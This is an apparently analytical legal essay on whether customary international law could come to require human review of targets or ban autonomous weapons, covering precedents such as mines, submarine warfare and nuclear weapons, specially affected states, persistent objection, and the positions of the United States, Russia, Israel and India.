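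Landmines are the most direct precedent for autonomous weapons, because a mine already fits the ICRC's definition of one. Nearly thirty years after the Ottawa treaty, customary law still permits states outside it to use anti-personnel mines with care. A customary rule on newer autonomous weapons could likewise require states to limit the area, record the launch and switch the weapon off, without banning it. States have already discussed similar measures in Geneva. The withdrawals from the mine treaty show that restraint among weapons-makers may last only until they feel threatened.

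The nuclear precedent suggests that a rule against fully autonomous attacks will not arise just because such attacks are rare. If armies develop weapons for such attacks, train with them and openly say that using them is lawful, a lack of confirmed attacks will not prove that the law forbids their use. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* already comes close to saying this.

Israel's claim that its analysts examine targets independently supports the duty to verify them, just as Syria's denials that it used gas supported the ban on chemical weapons. Doctors can identify sarin in a victim's blood, but nobody can tell from a bombed house whether an officer spent twenty seconds or two hours on the file. Without access to an army's records, a false claim about review is much harder to disprove, and other states have less reason to condemn it.

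British ministers described the targets of city bombing as military while aircraft burned residential districts. Abraham's sources said that Lavender's list sometimes included police officers and civil defence workers because the army had defined a Hamas operative broadly. These cases differ greatly in scale and intent, but in both a loose definition could make more people targets while officials continued to affirm the principle of distinction.

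The submarine case is the closest parallel to a rule requiring people to review targets. Like the London Protocol, such a rule would regulate what people must do before an attack without banning the technology. It would also make the technology less useful, because an army that checks every computer-generated target carefully loses some of its speed, much as a submarine lost its concealment when it surfaced.

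If the comparison holds, a human-control rule could survive in treaties and official statements while armies applied it to fewer cases. They might exempt urgent targets from full review and then describe more and more targets as urgent, much as navies treated merchant ships as part of the enemy's fleet if they carried guns or reported submarines. In a 2024 report, the ICRC warned of "corrosive tendencies" in how states interpret and apply IHL in general. A court might also find that an officer had failed to verify a target but hesitate to sentence him if the armies of the states judging him approved targets in the same way.

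There are two reasons to expect a rule on human control to fare better than the London Protocol did. Both sides in the world wars openly sank merchant ships without warning, but no government has publicly defended checking a target for a few seconds as sufficient. The practical excuse is also weaker for targeting software. A submarine had no space for another crew and often could not stay on the surface safely, whereas an army can usually take longer to check a building or a person at home.

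## Can objecting military powers stop the rule, or only exempt themselves?

In the CCW, one objecting government can hold up a text that an overwhelming majority wants, as Russia did at the November conference, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

No government has a formal veto over a customary rule. It can join enough other states in opposing an emerging rule to keep it from forming, which leaves every state free. If it objects only for itself, the rule may still form and bind everyone else. The International Law Commission treats these as separate situations, although one government may try to do both at once.

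Suppose the proposed rule requires a person to review each target. If the United States and Russia prevented the rule from forming, it would not bind Kenya or Norway either. If they were only persistent objectors, the rule would bind Kenya and Norway, and the United States and Russia would have to prove that they were exempt.

### Can a rule be general without the states that use the technology?

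Lawyers who think the military powers can block a rule usually rely on *North Sea Continental Shelf*. The ICJ required the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected" but did not define the phrase. In that case the test was mainly geographical. Judge Lachs noted in his dissent that 26 of the world's 130 states had no coast, and so had no special interest in joining the continental shelf convention quickly. That left 104 states, or four fifths, with a direct interest in the rule.

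The United States later used the phrase "specially affected states" to claim a larger say for military powers. In 1995 it told the ICJ that a customary ban on nuclear weapons could not arise over the objection of the nuclear-armed states, because the rule affected them most. Britain extended the argument to states that had such weapons on their territory. The Court found no customary ban, citing the continuing practice of deterrence, but it did not mention specially affected states. In *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller considers it possible but unconvincing to read the opinion as referring to them indirectly. Even on that reading, the Court left open whether the nuclear powers' opposition would defeat a rule that all other states supported.

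Bellinger and Haynes extended the American argument to the whole of IHL. In their view, a state needs a "distinctive history of participation" to be specially affected, and taking part in a war is not enough by itself. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* uses a similar test. Heller reads the manual as even less compromising than the 1995 statement, which left open the possibility that more than one nuclear power would have to object.

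Henckaerts (2007), in *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, replied that the law of war differs from the law of the sea. Only some states have a coast, he argued, but any state may find itself at war, so all of them have a legitimate interest in the rules. He accepted that states with more experience of war contribute more practice, but wrote that whether their practice also counts for more is a separate question.

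In 2018 the International Law Commission called the participation of specially affected states "an indispensable factor" in judging whether a practice is general. It described these states as those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, but added that the term does not refer to a state's relative power.

On this approach, armies that use AI to choose targets are plainly involved in the activity. A lawyer who claimed that custom requires a person to review every target would have to examine American, Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian practice. But that does not mean each of those governments has to agree. The Commission requires broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, and it does not say that one specially affected state can defeat a rule.

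The states that know the technology best do not form a single bloc against human control, and the American test also produces some awkward results when applied to them. Ukraine uses AI in combat every day in a war that has lasted for years, so its history is as distinctive as any state's, and it supports a strong human role. China may be able to build AI weapons on a very large scale, but it has not fought a major war since 1979, so its practice might count for less than Ukraine's under the American test.

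### Do the states under attack count too?

A rule on choosing targets also affects the states whose people are targeted. The Commission's examples support counting these states. For shipping rules, it looks to coastal states as well as the states whose flags the ships fly, and for foreign investment rules, to the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. The ICRC study similarly counted states whose people need humanitarian relief together with those that often provide it.

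Even the American sources leave some room to count occupied states as specially affected. Bellinger and Haynes quoted a scholar who included them, and the Pentagon's manual accepts that they might qualify. Heller points out that this could include weak states, although the manual does not explain how an occupied country could have a "distinctive history" of occupation in the numerical sense. He concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give states in the Global South significant power over custom. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, also wants to use the doctrine to strengthen their voice.

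American drone strikes in Pakistan drew on scores from the Skynet program, and Pakistan's delegation in Geneva worried about wording that might let a machine, rather than a person, exercise control. If being a target makes a state specially affected, that concern deserves extra weight. Iran has a similar claim because of the 2026 campaign. Palestine's case is more complicated because governments disagree about whether it is a state, and custom grows mainly from what states do and say.

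The clearest judicial support for giving weight to the views of states that suffer from a practice is Judge Petrén's 1974 dissent at the ICJ. Iceland had extended its exclusive fishing zone to 50 nautical miles in 1972, and Britain and West Germany challenged the extension before the court. Petrén wrote that the states whose interests such claims threatened had constantly protested. He considered their protests enough to prevent a new rule allowing wider zones, because the states it affected had not accepted it.

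Under Petrén's reasoning, it would be harder for states to lower the standard for checking targets. If the United States and Israel openly claimed that a few seconds of checking per target was enough, and other armies agreed, protests from the targeted states could keep that claim from becoming a general rule, provided those states were specially affected. They would have to protest the brief checks and not only the deaths. If the disagreement continued, neither side would get a new rule, and the existing duty to verify targets would remain.

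The argument has a practical weakness. Lawyers can easily find the practice of powerful states, which publish manuals, legal opinions and accounts of their operations. A country under attack may produce little beyond protests and speeches, which count as practice but which somebody has to collect.

### How much opposition is enough?

No court has said how many objecting states can stop a rule. The answer depends on how many states support the rule, and support differs greatly between the versions of human control.

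Almost every government accepts that people remain responsible for attacks. The United States, Russia, Israel and India also joined the September 2026 consensus that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, so no large group opposes that general principle. But Israel and Türkiye deny that it is a separate rule, and this disagreement about its legal status is a more serious obstacle to a customary rule than open opposition.

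The military powers hardly need to block a duty to review each target, because so few governments claim that one exists. Singapore and Finland, neither of which is a great power trying to avoid restrictions, also pointed to situations in which nobody could review an attack or call it off in time.

Opposition matters most for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that about half of the UN's 193 members supported a treaty by the middle of the November conference. Those governments do not all want the same ban, and a government can support a treaty without believing that a ban already exists. Several states that have or are developing the weapons oppose a treaty and say that existing law is enough. The nuclear precedent suggests that such a minority could prevent a general ban if its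 armed forces acted consistently with its legal statements.

Objections can also exclude a particular weapon from a rule. The ICRC study found a customary ban on causing widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. France, Britain and the United States had persistently objected to applying it to nuclear weapons, and Henckaerts wrote that, as a result, the rule had not come into existence for those weapons. The objections therefore limited the rule for all states, not only the three objectors. A duty of human review could form with a similar gap for missile defence, where the case against requiring prior human approval is strongest.

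If the military powers prevent a general rule, the states that want a treaty could still develop a duty of human control among themselves. The International Law Commission recognises particular custom, which binds only a limited group of states. These states are usually neighbours, but the Commission sees no reason why a common cause could not link them instead. Every state in the group would have to follow the duty and accept it as law, and it would not bind the United States or Russia. The Commission does not rule out that such a rule might later become general.

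### Where persistent objection comes from

The idea that a state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting to it rests largely on remarks in two old ICJ judgments. The Court did not need the idea to decide either case.

In 1949 the Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, whom his government blamed for a rebellion, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia claimed that Latin American custom allowed it to decide for itself that his offence was political and so entitled him to asylum. In the *Asylum* judgment of 1950, the Court found the region's practice too inconsistent to establish such a custom. It added that even if some Latin American states had one, Colombia could not rely on it against Peru, because Peru had repudiated the rule by not ratifying the conventions that contained it.

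The following year, in *Fisheries*, Britain challenged the lines from which Norway measured its territorial waters. The Court rejected the ten-mile limit that Britain proposed for bays. It then remarked that the limit would in any case "appear to be inapplicable as against Norway", which had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

The International Law Commission set out the conditions for such an exemption in its draft conclusion 15 and the commentary on it:

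- The objection must be clear. The state must leave no doubt that it rejects the emerging rule or does not intend the rule to bind it.
- Other states must know about it. A complaint inside a ministry does not count.
- It must come while the rule is forming. A state that first objects afterwards is simply refusing to obey.
- The state must maintain it persistently, both before and after the rule forms. It need not react on every occasion, but it must speak when silence would suggest that it had given up.
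- The state's objections must be consistent overall, without significant contradictions.

If the state abandons its objection, the rule binds it from then on.

Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, agrees with most of this but thinks the Commission should have put consistency in the conclusion, not just the commentary. A government could object often and still contradict itself now and then. Green's study of practice suggests that even one explicit statement accepting the rule can defeat a state's claim to be exempt from it, and he cites Türkiye's position on anti-personnel mines as an example.

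Green also argues that a state can object through statements alone, without acting on them. His example is Britain's objections to the ban on reprisals against civilians. Conduct can strengthen an objection but is not enough without a statement. A state would therefore gain no exemption by secretly launching weapons that choose their own targets, however often it did so.

### Does objecting work?

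The American lawyer Ted Stein reported in 1985 that, apart from the two ICJ cases, he had found no state that had claimed or received an exemption as a persistent objector. He still expected governments to use the principle more, because conferences and UN votes were making it easier to see new rules coming. The same year, Jonathan Charney doubted that objectors could remain exempt once a rule had settled, and thought objecting was mainly useful as leverage while states were still working out the rule. Patrick Dumberry called the concept incoherent and ineffective in 2010.

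Green argues that the persistent objector rule exists. He rejects Anthony D'Amato's 2014 claim that states have never invoked it, but he also thinks that writers who see a wealth of examples exaggerate. He finds that states use the rule rarely, though more often in this century than before. A substantial minority of the International Law Commission's members doubted the rule, but no government that wrote to the Commission raised concerns about including it. Switzerland accepted the principle but noted that it had never used it.

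Individual states have had little success in exempting themselves from customary rules by objecting. Several states resisted a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, but gave up as part of a wider agreement on the law of the sea. The International Law Commission concludes from this that an objection can be difficult to maintain, but it still recognises the persistent objector rule. The United States objected to a ban on executing people for crimes they committed as children. In 2002 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights rejected that objection in the case of Michael Domingues, a prisoner in Nevada, because it considered the ban a norm from which no state could exempt itself.

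Charney's account probably fits military AI best. Objecting states may not secure a lasting legal exemption, but by objecting now they can still affect what the rule contains. Objections from Israel, Russia and the United States have already helped keep stricter language out of the Geneva texts.

### A model objection

The clearest modern example of such an objection concerns nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning them. The United States, Britain and France, which had stayed away from the negotiations, issued a joint statement the same day, quoted in Rietiker (2017), *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or "Much Ado About Nothing?"*. They said that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty and that it would not change their legal obligations. They also rejected any claim that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed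 to its development.

The statement meets the conditions well. It was public and unambiguous, and it came more than three years before the treaty took effect. It also expressly mentioned custom, so nobody could mistake it for only a refusal to sign. The five original nuclear powers, including Russia and China, made a similar joint statement in October 2018, which helped show persistence.

By denying that the treaty contributed to custom in any way, the three governments contested the rule's existence for everyone, as well as its application to themselves. The UK government was even plainer in its *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, saying it would not accept an argument that the treaty developed custom binding on Britain "or on other non-parties". Britain could not make a persistent objection on behalf of Brazil or Japan, but it could argue that no such rule existed.

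Rietiker doubts that the statement has much legal effect, partly because a persistent objector can exempt itself from a rule but cannot prevent it from forming. That is true of a lone objector, but when three nuclear powers reject a rule together and their allies agree, their position is also evidence that states have not generally accepted the rule.

No military power has made a statement about human control over AI targeting as complete as the 2017 objection. Türkiye came closest in September 2026, when its delegate denied that the Geneva report's wording was settled custom but did not say that Türkiye would refuse a customary rule if one formed later.

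### Four military powers

For each possible rule, the table rates how strong a claim to exemption the United States, Russia, Israel and India could make if the rule became custom, based on their records up to December 2026.

| State | People remain responsible | Judgement and control suited to the circumstances | A person reviews each target | Ban on weapons that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
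| United States | None | Weak | Plausible | Strong |
| Russia | None | Weak on the principle, stronger against a common standard | Plausible | Strong |
| Israel | None | Doubtful | Strong for autonomous weapons, weak for software | Plausible |
| India | None | None | Weak | Weak |

**The United States** voted for the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the one of 2025. The two yes votes do not undermine an objection to a ban, because neither resolution declared one. They would have done so if the text had stated that the law requires a person to decide. The 2025 no vote is not a legal objection either, because it does not identify the duty that the government rejects. The *Law of War Manual* is much better evidence of an objection. In it, the Pentagon has publicly stated since 2015 that the law does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons. The manual also describes the persistent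 objector rule, so American lawyers know what it requires.

The United States has a weaker record of objecting to a duty of judgement and control. In September 2026 the US delegation praised the Geneva report for explaining why both are necessary to comply with the law. If customary law came to require them, other states could cite that praise against a US claim to be exempt.

Russia has the most consistent voting record, with three votes against. But the Lieber Institute reports that Russia told the First Committee in 2025 that moving the talks out of the CCW would be "counterproductive", so its votes may reflect a view about the forum. Russia's more useful objection is its rejection of "meaningful human control" as a single international standard.

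Russia accepts that people must remain responsible and that control matters, and it lists ways to exercise control, including limits on targets, area and time and the ability to switch a weapon off. But it refuses to let other states set a threshold for operators' involvement or for real-time supervision. Because it disputes the definition of control rather than the duty to exercise it, Russia probably could not claim an exemption if custom came to require some human control. It would have a stronger claim to exemption from a minimum review time or a duty to watch the weapon throughout its flight.

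Israel made the most precise legal objection when its delegate in Geneva denied that judgement and control are a separate rule, or that each use of an autonomous weapon requires a human determination. Israel's change from abstaining to voting against does not undermine this objection, because abstaining does not signal acceptance. Its decision to join the consensus a few days later is harder to reconcile with the objection, but the text did not contain the duty Israel had rejected.

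The objection does not obviously cover software such as Lavender, for which the IDF has said that an analyst must independently examine every target. If Israel described this as a legal requirement, it would accept a duty it might later want to escape. As an internal procedure, it commits Israel to much less.

India voted against the 2023 resolution but not the one in 2024, and its main complaint was about parallel talks outside the CCW. It also praised the elements agreed in September 2026, which is closer to support than to objection.

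The Commission requires a clear objection, and India's refusal to start treaty negotiations is not one. A government may refuse to negotiate because it rejects the duty, dislikes the forum, or thinks existing law already covers the matter. In *Asylum* the Court treated Peru's failure to ratify as a repudiation, but that failure was less ambiguous because the unratified conventions contained the rule in dispute. Colombia also had to prove a regional custom that Peru had accepted.

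### Can a state object while promising that humans decide?

The United States could object to a legal duty of human control without contradicting Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would always make the final decisions. A state may follow a practice while denying that the law requires it, as the United States does when it applies its military manuals in civil wars. Objecting to the duty would protect its freedom to change the policy later.

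Making that position clear is difficult. If officials keep promising that humans will decide, without adding that the law leaves them free to do otherwise, other governments may reasonably conclude that the state accepts a duty. In an earlier version of its commentary, which Green quotes, the International Law Commission said a state should repeat its objection when, for example, other states reaffirm the rule at a conference it attends. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports a further round of negotiations, so there will be many such occasions, and a delegation that wants an exemption will have to speak up at them.

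Objecting openly to the rule is politically difficult. A government would have to announce that it is legally free to let a machine choose whom to kill, while assuring its public that it never would. The nuclear powers could defend deterrence openly because it was already their declared policy. Most governments that use AI for targeting say they will keep humans in the decision, so they may prefer to argue about what counts as human control.

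### What no objection can remove

An objection works only against a rule that is still forming. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are already law, so it is too late to object to them. A state fully exempt from a duty to review each target would still have to do everything feasible to verify that the target was lawful. If one of its officers approved a strike in 20 seconds without opening the file, the state could still be in breach if it was feasible for him to open it.

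The dispute over whether IHL already requires human control also affects who can claim an exemption. If the ICRC is right that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects, Israel and the United States cannot exempt themselves by objecting now. They can if control is a new duty. Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient does not exempt it either, because it cannot object to whatever that law turns out to require.

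The second limit is peremptory norms, which are rules that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions, such as the bans on genocide and torture. The International Law Commission confirmed in its 2022 conclusions on these norms that persistent objection does not work against them, and its list of examples included the basic rules of IHL. No government could therefore exempt itself from the ban on deliberately attacking civilians by objecting to it.

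Human control is not a peremptory norm. Rietiker argues that the use of nuclear weapons can breach peremptory norms, including the right to life, and a campaigner could make a similar argument about autonomous weapons. But the campaigner would have to show that attacking without human control itself breaches a peremptory norm. States have not yet agreed that human control is a separate customary duty, let alone one without exceptions.

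The Martens clause is a less certain limit. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed the clause to cover cases the new rules did not settle. In its modern form, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It appears in Additional Protocol I and in the preamble to the CCW, which the United States, Russia, Israel and India have joined.

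Lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only reminds states that custom still applies where treaties are silent, so it places no new obligation on an objector. Others use it to interpret unclear rules in favour of protecting people. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, and a weapon that offends them is unlawful even without a treaty or custom against it. The clause would override an objection to a new duty of human control only on this broadest reading.

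The nuclear weapons case offers little support for the broadest reading of the Martens Clause. Russia argued that modern treaties had made the clause redundant, while Britain said that it did not make any weapon illegal by itself. The ICJ rejected the idea that the clause was obsolete and called it an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But it found no general ban on nuclear weapons, although the humanitarian objections to them were at least as strong as those to autonomous weapons.

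According to the Lieber Institute, Russia now lists the Martens clause among the existing rules it considers sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. Because it has relied on the clause to resist a treaty, it would find it hard to call the clause redundant again. Russia's position gives a court a reason to interpret "feasible" precautions strictly when a machine has chosen the target, though it does not commit Russia to a duty of human control.
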